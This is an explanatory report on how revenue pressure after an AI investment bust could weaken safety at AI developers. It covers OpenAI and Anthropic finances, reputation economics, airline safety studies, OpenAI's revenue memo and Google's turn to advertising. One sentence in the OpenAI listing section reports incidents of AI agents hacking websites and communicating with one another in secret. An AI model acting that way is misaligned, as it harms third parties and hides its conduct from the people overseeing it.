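# How revenue pressure after an AI investment bust could affect safety

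## How AI firms are funded and what a bust would change

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have spent more than their customers pay them for most of their history. Investors cover the difference because they expect large profits later. An investment bust, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in both the money investors will put into AI firms and the prices they pay for them, would remove much of this funding. Surviving firms would have to cover more of their costs from sales, and sooner. How a firm earns its money affects safety in a broad sense, including whether a chatbot flatters its users, which uses a developer permits, and how long staff test a model before release.

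One view is that a bust would make AI less safe because firms desperate for income would turn to advertising and products designed to hold attention, loosen their usage rules, and rush their launches. Another view is that a bust would make AI safer because developers would have less money to race one another to build ever larger models, and firms that sell reliability to businesses would have an advantage. Both views could be partly right, since a firm might train fewer giant models and still fill its chatbot with advertisements. By December 2026, no general bust had tested either view. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion in a record stock market listing, while its rival OpenAI was struggling to close a much smaller private round.

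### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The most obvious source of funding is sales. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions and charges businesses and programmers for using its models. It has also sold advertising since February 2026, and by August the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on business customers. Businesses that pay according to how much they use supplied about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

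A firm can also sell shares (equity), in private funding rounds or to the public through a listing. Shareholders cannot demand their money back, but they buy in the hope that the firm will grow, and a firm that disappoints them gets less for the next shares it sells. A firm that borrows must repay its lenders with interest. Dina notes that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

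Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their older businesses, but the spending has strained even their finances. By June 2025, the biggest technology companies had put a record 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending such as data centers and chips, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Meta later sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet. By June 2026, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

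Cloud and chip companies are an unusual source of funding because they finance their own customers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of Nvidia investing $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing, and it received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In a bust, the supplier could become unable to invest just as the customer stops ordering.

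The largest cost is compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips in data centers. Developers need it both to train new models and to run finished ones for users. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. The products already on sale brought in several times what they cost to run, and much of the difference went into the next generation of models. In principle, a firm in that position could survive a bust by training less.

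Anthropic must pay for much of the computing capacity it has reserved even if its customers use little of it, and many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. The company told prospective shareholders that it “must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly” to meet these commitments. Some of the contracts are easier to end. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

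### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

Press reports about the two companies mix several measures. Revenue is what a firm has earned from customers over a stated period. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion for July to September 2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

An annualized run rate scales recent revenue, from a quarter, a month or even a single day, up to a full year. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion. OpenAI's forecast for calendar 2026 was about $35 billion, so its run rate was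 about 40% higher than the revenue it expected for the year.

Part of that gap comes from growth during the year, and part may come from how OpenAI calculates the number. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company adds income from active subscriptions to a year's projection of usage. In October, OpenAI reported a run rate $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier, at a time when its quarterly sales had risen by half.

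OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion including the shares it gave to staff as pay, and $10.9 billion excluding them. Operating loss differs from cash burn, the amount by which money leaving a firm exceeds money coming in. Pay in shares uses no cash, while buying servers uses a lot at once, though accountants spread the cost over years. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini.

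OpenAI was struggling to raise more money. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was asking for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

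Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from a filing with the US securities regulator, while OpenAI's mostly come from leaks. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares and had risen in value (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

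*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its November listing added to this. Dina puts the size of the sale at more than $100 billion, but Landymore puts it at $81 billion.

Against these reserves, Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, while four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion in revenue. But the payments may not be evenly spread, and the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*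 (2026).

### How long OpenAI's money would last

A firm's runway is how long its money will last, calculated as reserves divided by yearly burn. For OpenAI, $130 billion divided by the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027 gives 3.25 years, so its money would last until the spring of 2030. This assumes that OpenAI can spend all $130 billion and that its burn stays at $40 billion a year.

The second assumption is generous. In July OpenAI projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate the reserves would be gone around May 2029. (The forecasts date from different months, so this is a rough splice.)

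The forecast for 2027 also depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. If sales fall short, each missing dollar adds to the burn, less whatever OpenAI saves by not having to serve that customer. With *R* for 2027 revenue in billions of dollars and *s* for the share of the shortfall that OpenAI saves in costs:

burn = 40 + (105 − *R*) × (1 − *s*)

The table uses two values of *s*, one half and zero. Zero would describe a firm whose contracts fix all its costs. The calculations assume that the firm raises no money from new shares or loans and that its cash burn stays at the 2027 level.

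| 2027 revenue | Burn, half of shortfall saved | Runway | Burn, nothing saved | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn (OpenAI's forecast) | $40bn | 3.3 years | $40bn | 3.3 years |
| $70bn (sales double) | $57.5bn | 2.3 years | $75bn | 1.7 years |
| $50bn (no growth on November's run rate) | $67.5bn | 1.9 years | $95bn | 1.4 years |

These figures are illustrations, and managers who saw sales stall would presumably cut spending well before the money ran out. Partners' funding is a bigger unknown. OpenAI's July plan put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion through 2030, and Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. If they pulled out, OpenAI would have to pay for the capacity itself or do without it. An extra $10 billion a year would cut the 1.9 years in the bottom row to 1.7. Partners' access to money depends in turn on developers' sales. Shares in CoreWeave,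 which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12% on December 4, partly on the news of OpenAI's flat revenue.

Still, OpenAI's cash would last well over a year even in the harshest case in the table. The $20 billion round would cover six months of forecast burn, and the part still missing would cover less than three. So a shortage of cash was not OpenAI's main problem in December 2026.

### Cash, growth and rivals

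AI firms face at least three kinds of financial pressure, though people often speak of them as one. A firm is under cash pressure when it has no clear way to pay its coming bills from reserves, sales and the funding it can get. A large enough loan would solve this problem. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in that position in December 2026.

A firm with plenty of cash can still face pressure to grow, because its managers have to persuade investors that the company will be worth more later. This pressure is strongest before a funding round or a listing, when investors set the price. Dina reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in 2027 and that two investors thought it might have to do so below its $1.25 trillion valuation. The pressure continues after a listing because shareholders reprice the company every trading day.

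Anthropic has some protection from revenue pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that its founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside shareholders can hardly outvote the founders on those matters, but they can sell their shares, and Anthropic needs to grow to meet its computing contracts regardless of who holds the votes.

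Competition puts pressure even on a firm with ample cash and patient owners, because customers leave for better or cheaper models. Forlini links OpenAI's flat autumn partly to a poor reception for its GPT-6.2 model, and reports that Google's Neon was taking market share. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

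A bust would affect each pressure differently. It would make cash scarcer almost by definition. Investors might demand profit instead of growth, which can require different products. Competition might ease if rivals cut their budgets, or intensify if they fought over fewer customers. It therefore matters why a developer introduces advertising or shortens its testing. If a well-funded firm did so in response to a competitor, that is weak evidence of what a firm short of cash would do.

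### Likely survivors

The profitable technology groups are the most likely to survive a bust, since search, cloud services and online shopping would still bring in money. A crash might even strengthen them. After the dot-com collapse of 2000, newcomers bought fiber-optic cable cheaply and used it for decades. AI chips, however, lose most of their economic value within a few years, and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a glut of old chips would not help newcomers challenge firms that can afford the latest ones. The main pressure on these groups comes from competition. Shareholders add some pressure to grow, particularly if they come to see AI spending as wasteful, but the groups are very unlikely to run out of cash.

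Independent frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic face all three pressures, to degrees that depend on their reserves and contracts. Based on the figures above, OpenAI would be the first to face cash pressure, and it already faces growth pressure. Anthropic is exposed to a fall in demand that would leave it paying for computing its customers no longer want. Developers can also lose their independence, as xAI, which makes the Grok models, did when it became part of SpaceX.

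Small application firms build products such as companion chatbots, usually on rented models. They have no commitments on the scale of $895 billion, and price wars among model developers lower their costs. But few have large reserves or a parent company to support them, so most would face cash pressure within months if investors stopped funding them. Those that could not find a buyer would have to get more revenue from their existing users.

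## Why firms short of money take more risks with quality and safety

A firm can make money by quietly lowering quality if its customers cannot check it before they buy. A garage can skip part of a service, and an AI developer can skip some of the testing on a new model. Apart from the law and managers' consciences, what mainly stops them is the prospect of losing customers who find out. In economists' models, this restraint weakens when a firm is short of money.

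### What a firm stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers hear of it and stop buying. Even then, a firm will cheat unless it earns a steady profit on honest sales. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm has no future profit to protect. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality they can verify, so good quality requires a price above cost.

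Suppose that honest sales earn a profit of *π* a year, and that a shortcut would bring a one-off gain of *G* but cost the firm all its later profits. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, and the discount rate, *r*, measures how much less. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. An endless stream of *π* a year, starting next year, is worth *π*/*r* today, so the firm refuses the shortcut if

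*G* < *π* / *r*

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same condition in terms of prices. The price of a good product must exceed its cost by at least *r* times what the firm would save by cutting quality to the minimum. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro treats this premium as the firm's return on the money it spent building its reputation.

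Suppose a firm earns a profit of 10 a year and could gain 50 from a shortcut that would end those profits. At a discount rate of 10%, the lost profits are worth 100 today, so the firm refuses. Above 20%, they are worth less than the shortcut. At 30%, for example, they are worth only 33, so the firm takes the shortcut, even though its managers, product and customers are the same.

Scarce capital raises a firm's discount rate because it makes waiting for income expensive. If a firm can raise money only by promising investors a 30% annual return, each dollar it earns today saves it from owing $1.30 next year. A firm that cannot raise money on any terms may strongly prefer cash this month to a much larger sum next year.

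Doubt about survival has the same effect as a higher discount rate, since a firm that closes next year will not miss the customers it would have lost the year after. Let *q* be the chance that the firm survives each year. Cheating then costs it

*πq* / (1 + *r* − *q*)

which equals *π*/*r* when survival is certain. The table gives this loss for a firm with a yearly profit of 10. Each figure is also the size of the shortcut at which the firm would start to cheat.

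| Chance of surviving each year | *r* = 10% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 95% | 63 | 38 | 27 |
| 90% | 45 | 30 | 23 |
| 80% | 27 | 20 | 16 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the shortcut worth 50 becomes attractive once the yearly risk of failure is a little over 8%. A firm with a 10% risk behaves like one that is sure to survive but discounts the future at 22%. Cheap loans would not fix this if managers doubted that the firm would survive to repay them. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the shortcut itself keeps the firm in business, for instance by covering next month's wages. That would make the shortcut even more tempting.

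A bust could change expected profits too. The calculation so far assumes constant profit, but most of the value of a young AI firm comes from expected growth. If profit grows at a yearly rate *g*, the loss becomes *π*/(*r* − *g*). With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the firm in the example would lose 200, compared with 100 if it stopped expecting growth. However, a firm that outlasts its rivals may expect higher profits than before and have more reason to protect its reputation, so the model does not imply that every survivor of a bust would behave worse.

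Klein and Leffler assumed that customers learn of bad quality by the next time they buy. Shapiro also considered customers who notice late or not at all. If customers have only an even chance of noticing, the firm's expected loss from cutting quality halves, which has the same effect on the firm as doubling its discount rate. Delay also makes shortcuts more tempting. If customers take three years to notice and the firm can repeat the shortcut every year until they do, then at a discount rate of 10% the yearly saving needed to tempt it falls by about 70%. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may fail to judge even after the purchase. So even a firm under no financial strain can have a weak commercial reason to be careful about safety.

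Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that borrowing can make a firm's promises of quality less believable, but can make them more believable if the firm's assets would fetch a good price in liquidation. For example, the owners of a debt-free firm with valuable buildings could run down its reputation, sell the buildings and keep the money. If the firm had borrowed, lenders would take much of the money, so the owners would have less to gain. AI chips lose their value quickly, so debt is more likely to weaken a developer's incentive to maintain quality than to strengthen it.

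### When other people bear the loss

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. We have so far assumed that the firm bears all the losses from its mistakes, even if they come late, but this limit changes what shareholders want when the firm is close to failing.

Suppose a firm owes lenders 100 next year and its assets will be worth only 90 if it operates cautiously. The lenders would get 90 and the owners nothing. The firm could instead take a gamble, such as rushing the launch of an unproven product, with a 30% chance of making the firm worth 150 and a 70% chance of leaving it worth 20. The gamble lowers the firm's average value from 90 to 59. But if it succeeds, the owners keep the 50 left after repaying the lenders, so their average return rises from nothing to 15, while the lenders' falls from 90 to 44.

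Economists call it gambling for resurrection when a firm close to failure takes large risks because its lenders would bear much of the loss. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, Brander and Lewis model competing firms and show that shareholders of an indebted firm favor more aggressive strategies because lenders absorb the worst outcomes. This effect is probably weaker for AI developers than for airlines or retailers, because much of the developers' money comes from shareholders, who would bear the losses themselves. Long computing contracts might change that, because a supplier that is still owed money under a contract is in much the same position as a lender.

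The people who bear the loss may have no dealings with the firm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party which could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to take care, even if courts hold it fully liable. For example, a developer might be able to spend $5 million on a safeguard against a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. If a bust cuts those assets to $1 billion, its expected loss falls to $1 million, and it no longer has that reason.

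OpenAI has enough in reserve, in principle, to pay for damage on that scale, but not for a pandemic. Even in good times, a developer's assets are too small to cover the largest harms, so a bust would make an existing problem somewhat worse.

### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good place to test these ideas because their accounts are public and their accidents are hard to hide. The best-known study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990), followed 35 large American passenger carriers from 1957 to 1986. It related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Because a crash costs money, comparing accidents with profits in the same year could confuse cause with effect. The analysis also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, operations in Alaska, and year-to-year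 changes that affected all airlines.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size, but the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This is evidence against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety, because the comparison removes differences in general management quality between airlines.

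The effect depended on carrier size. At small carriers, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while at the largest ones Rose found no clear effect. Accidents are too rare for this difference to be statistically conclusive, so Rose also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in death, serious injury or major damage, at 26 carriers from 1981 to 1986. Each additional percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers and about 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large carriers, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Incident figures are less reliable than accident figures because a careful carrier may report more hazards.

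Rose suggests that large carriers may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may give them less freedom to cut corners. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble large carriers in their access to capital, but no agency inspects them as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects a major airline.

Earlier studies of American airlines found little connection between finances and accidents, perhaps because they covered few carriers and few years. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's actual performance and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated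 with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

This conflicts with the simple claim that poorer firms are more dangerous. One possible explanation is that managers just short of a target can still hope to reach it with a few small cuts, while those far below it cannot. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet a target. Rose's method assumed that higher profit always pushes safety in the same direction, so it could not have detected this pattern. If Madsen is right, pressure to meet a goal could do more harm than a shortage of money, and a well-funded firm with an ambitious sales target would also be at risk.

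Airlines in financial trouble also give passengers worse service. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) measured quality by mishandled baggage and late flights, using a method meant to separate the effects of financial trouble from its causes. Quality fell when airlines were in distress but not bankrupt, and was higher in bankruptcy than in distress. This fits the reputation model, because American bankruptcy law lets an airline keep flying while it stops paying many of its old debts. The airline regains some cash and, if the reorganization looks likely to succeed, has a reason to protect its reputation. The dangerous period would then be the months before a firm fails or restructures, when it still has to pay all its debts and hopes to avoid collapse.

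### Evidence from other industries

One measure of a supermarket's quality is whether its goods are in stock. In *Running on Empty?*, Matsa (2011) tracked missing items using data the US government collects to calculate consumer prices. Supermarket firms that took on heavy debt ran out of stock more often. Keeping shelves full ties up cash, while empty shelves drive shoppers to other stores only gradually.

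Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* that recalls of defective products were more likely at firms with more debt or a higher risk of failure. Recalls are closer to the concerns about AI than empty shelves are, since a defective product can injure people. But a recall happens only if someone finds the defect and the firm or a regulator acts, so the number of recalls is an imperfect guide to the number of defects.

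*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American workplaces rose with the employer's debt and after cash shortfalls, and fell when the employer received extra cash. The effect of extra cash suggests that some firms would have spent more on safety if they could have afforded to. Maintenance and training may simply be among the easiest expenses to put off, which would explain the pattern without assuming that firms were gambling recklessly or planning to exploit customers.

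These studies make it likely that financial strain lowers quality and safety in at least some firms, though the effects Rose measured are modest and nearly vanish among large carriers. The studies are weaker evidence about a general bust. Rose adjusted for whatever was common to all airlines in a given year, which separated the effects of financial strain from those of changes in technology, but also removed the effect of any industry-wide slump. In such a slump, a firm's customers may have nowhere better to go because its rivals have also cut quality, so each firm would lose less by cutting its own.

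### OpenAI's revenue memo and delayed listing

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the company's decision not to list its shares that year with an argument that fits this theory well. He said in an interview that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The interview followed a run of incidents in which AI agents hacked websites and communicated with one another in secret. Altman said OpenAI had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to allow more time for safety work.

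OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay its IPO. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in May its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about missed revenue targets and large spending commitments, and had privately suggested waiting until 2027. Ma reports that by June OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, and that the stock market listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was among its main considerations. SpaceX shares had jumped at first and then tumbled. Altman denied that markets were the reason, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). His safety explanation may be sincere, but OpenAI was considering a delay for other reasons months before he gave it.

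On December 3, less than twelve weeks after the interview, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff in a memo about preparing for the listing that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's "north star", and that they should consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. Weekly user numbers, previously the most prized figure, were now a "proxy" that needs a second step to turn into revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months.

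Time-discounted revenue is the present value of expected future sales, so it closely resembles the *π*/*r* of the reputation model. If OpenAI applied it with a low discount rate and an honest forecast, a shortcut that later drove customers away would count against a project. A high rate would reward speed. Delaying a launch by two months for more testing reduces the present value of its revenue by 1.6% at a yearly rate of 10%, and by 4.3% at 30%. Unlike the model, which uses profit, a revenue target leaves out the money a firm saves by cutting its safety staff. It therefore gives managers no direct reward for those cuts, but it does penalize delays.

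The six-month horizon is harder to reconcile with careful work on safety. Some research into how to control future models will bring in no revenue in six months, and perhaps none ever. But the reason Brockman gave for the horizon was how fast AI changes, not a lack of money. The memo also made exceptions for long-term bets, such as using AI to develop drugs, and for keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier. OpenAI expects those models to be the most important basis of its revenue over the next two years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report on the memo.

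Brockman also told staff in the memo to welcome pressures that encourage financial discipline "but resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). This is a real qualification, but it is much less specific than the rest of the memo. An employee can calculate a project's expected revenue over six months, while deciding whether a pressure gets in the way of the mission takes judgment and possibly an argument with a manager. Yildirim concludes that if the report of the memo is accurate, safety is not OpenAI's key priority in the months before the listing. This goes somewhat further than the text supports, since Brockman called revenue the most important *business* metric and did not rank it against safety.

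The memo is good evidence that a planned listing can put pressure on a company before it happens. Altman had said that staying private would leave OpenAI freer to act against its shareholders' interests, but its president was soon preparing staff for scrutiny by future shareholders. OpenAI was under pressure to show growth and keep up with Anthropic, but it was not short of cash. It was missing its revenue target, so Madsen's finding about goals may be more relevant here than the studies of firms near bankruptcy. The memo contains an instruction, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI shortened a safety test because of it.

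OpenAI also has a lot to lose. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in December, a scandal that cut its value by 1% would erase $12.5 billion, more than its third-quarter revenue. Under the reputation model, OpenAI should turn down any shortcut worth less than that if it expects the shortcut to cause such a scandal.

### How AI firms differ from airlines

Many harms from AI are harder to trace to a company than a plane crash is to an airline. A person whose chatbot has encouraged a bad decision may never blame the chatbot, and the victim of a fraudulent message usually cannot tell which model wrote it, if any did. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify the maker of a bad product, the damage falls on every firm in the industry. Each firm then bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

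In the reputation model, a shortage of money changes a firm's decision only when customers have a moderate chance of tracing the harm. Suppose the firm with a yearly profit of 10 considers a shortcut worth 10. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is 5 at a discount rate of 10% and less than 2 at 30%, so the firm takes the shortcut in both cases. If the chance is 50%, the expected losses are 50 and 17, and it refuses in both. If it is 20%, the losses are 20 and 7, so the firm refuses when capital is cheap and takes the shortcut when it is expensive. A bust would therefore do most damage where customers sometimes notice poor quality, as they might with a model that makes more errors after a hurried launch. It would matter less for harms that nobody can trace, because a rich developer has little more commercial reason than a poor one to prevent them.

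Concern for reputation also protects only the people whose opinion affects sales. An airline's passengers are both its customers and the people at risk. But a chatbot's users may enjoy flattery that is bad for them, and the people endangered by a model that helps someone build a weapon may never have used it. If advertisers pay for the service, the firm has to satisfy them as well as its users. In such cases a firm could keep a good reputation with its paying customers and still cause harm.

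Unlike an airline, an AI developer short of cash can also train a smaller model or postpone the next one. That would save far more than cutting its safety team and might leave it with a less dangerous product, whereas an airline that skips maintenance flies the same aircraft at greater risk. The airline studies cannot show whether a developer would scale back training or cut safety work. They are probably a better guide to small application firms, which rent their models and so have no training to postpone. In size and access to money, those firms are also closer to the small carriers where Rose found the strongest effect.

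## Google's turn to advertising after the dot-com crash

When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, Google was a small company with a popular free search engine, rising losses and founders who distrusted advertising. A year later it was profitable, and ads brought in most of its revenue. This looks like a clear precedent for a bust pushing AI firms toward advertising. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, goes further, arguing that the crash led Google to invent a new economic system based on watching people, but Google's accounts support only part of that story.

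### From licensing to search ads

Sergey Brin and Larry Page objected to advertising before they founded Google. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 paper on their prototype, the two Stanford graduate students warned that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", and that this bias would be very difficult to detect. They thought it crucial for academics to run at least one competitive, transparent search engine.

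They founded Google that September and at first licensed its technology to other websites. According to Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company had revenue of $220,000 and a net loss of $6.1 million in 1999. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins invested $25 million that year.

Google's founders accepted advertising before the crash. In the first quarter of 2000, the company's sales staff began selling short text ads that appeared beside the results of particular searches, and advertisers paid according to how many people saw them. The NASDAQ, the stock exchange where many internet companies were listed, had the worst week in its history in the week of April 10.

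In *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*, Zuboff (2019) describes what followed as a panic. Some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, and the journalist Steven Levy wrote that the venture capitalists were "screaming bloody murder". By December, according to the Wall Street Journal, technology investors wanted "sustained and exponential profits". Brin and Page gave a calmer account in the prospectus, writing that their investors "were patient and willing to stay with Google". They had reasons to be polite, since they were about to sell shares to the public and two of those investors sat on their board.

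Google's accounts suggest that the pressure was real. The company lost $14.7 million in 2000 and ended the year with $19.1 million in cash and short-term investments. At that rate, the money would have lasted about 16 months, less than half of OpenAI's runway in December 2026. However, Google also raised money that year. Its shareholders' equity rose by $7 million despite the loss, which implies that it issued roughly $19 million of new shares, though perhaps before the crash.

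In the last quarter of 2000, Google launched AdWords, a self-service system that let even small businesses write ads and choose which searches would trigger them. Advertisers still paid per view. The table lists the main changes in Google's advertising alongside its finances.

| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Cash at year end | Changes to advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.2m | –$6.1m | $20.0m | None |
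| 2000 | $19.1m | –$14.7m | $19.1m | First search ads (before the crash); AdWords (after it) |
| 2001 | $86.4m | $7.0m | $33.6m | None listed in the prospectus |
| 2002 | $347.8m | $99.7m | $146.3m | AdWords sold only by the click |
| 2003 | $961.9m | $105.6m | $334.7m | Ads on other websites, matched to the content of the page |

Google earned $66.9 million from advertising in 2001. Its other revenue, including licensing, was $19.5 million, enough to cover about a quarter of its costs. Without ads, Google would have needed to find more investors, shrink drastically or sell itself. But the ads that made it profitable were simple. Google matched them to the words of a search and sold them by the view, and introduced its more sophisticated auction later.

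### How the click auction worked

A company that charges by the view earns as much from an ad that everyone ignores as from one that many people find useful. Overture, a rival search company, had already developed an auction in which advertisers bid for high positions in its listings. In the first quarter of 2002, Google began to sell AdWords only by the click, using an auction that differed from Overture's in one important way. It ran for every search, and in simplified form it had four steps:

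1. Each advertiser chose keywords and named the most it would pay for a click.
2. Google estimated each ad's click rate, the share of people who would click on it after seeing it.
3. Google multiplied the bid by the click rate and put the ad with the highest result at the top.
4. When someone clicked, the advertiser paid the lowest price that would have kept its position.

The result in step 3 is the most that Google could expect to earn from showing the ad once. The price in step 4 follows from it:

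price per click = (next ad's bid × next ad's click rate) / own click rate

Google rounded this up to the next cent, and the advertiser in last place paid a minimum of 5 cents. (The real system also took account of other signs of relevance.)

In the prospectus, Google gave the example of Pat, Betty and Joe, who bid $1.00, $0.60 and $0.50 for the same keyword. If their ads have equal click rates, the bids alone decide the order, and they pay 61, 51 and 5 cents. The outcome changes if some ads are more appealing, for example if 10 of every 1,000 people who see Pat's ad click on it, compared with 30 for Betty's and 16 for Joe's.

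| Position | Advertiser | Bid | Clicks per 1,000 views | Bid × clicks | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betty | $0.60 | 30 | $18 | $0.34 |
| 2 | Pat | $1.00 | 10 | $10 | $0.81 |
| 3 | Joe | $0.50 | 16 | $8 | $0.05 |

Betty now takes the top position and pays less than half as much per click as Pat, who bid more. An advertiser whose ad drew only 2 clicks per 1,000 views would have to bid more than $9 to displace her. Google also benefits. If the page had room for only one ad, ranking by bid alone would give the space to Pat, whose 10 clicks at 61 cents would earn Google $6.10. Betty's 30 clicks at 34 cents would earn $10.20.

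So the auction gave Google a financial reason to show people ads they wanted to click on. Those ads weren't necessarily good for them, since a misleading headline can attract many clicks from people who then regret it. Still, the auction was an improvement on selling the top position to whoever paid most.

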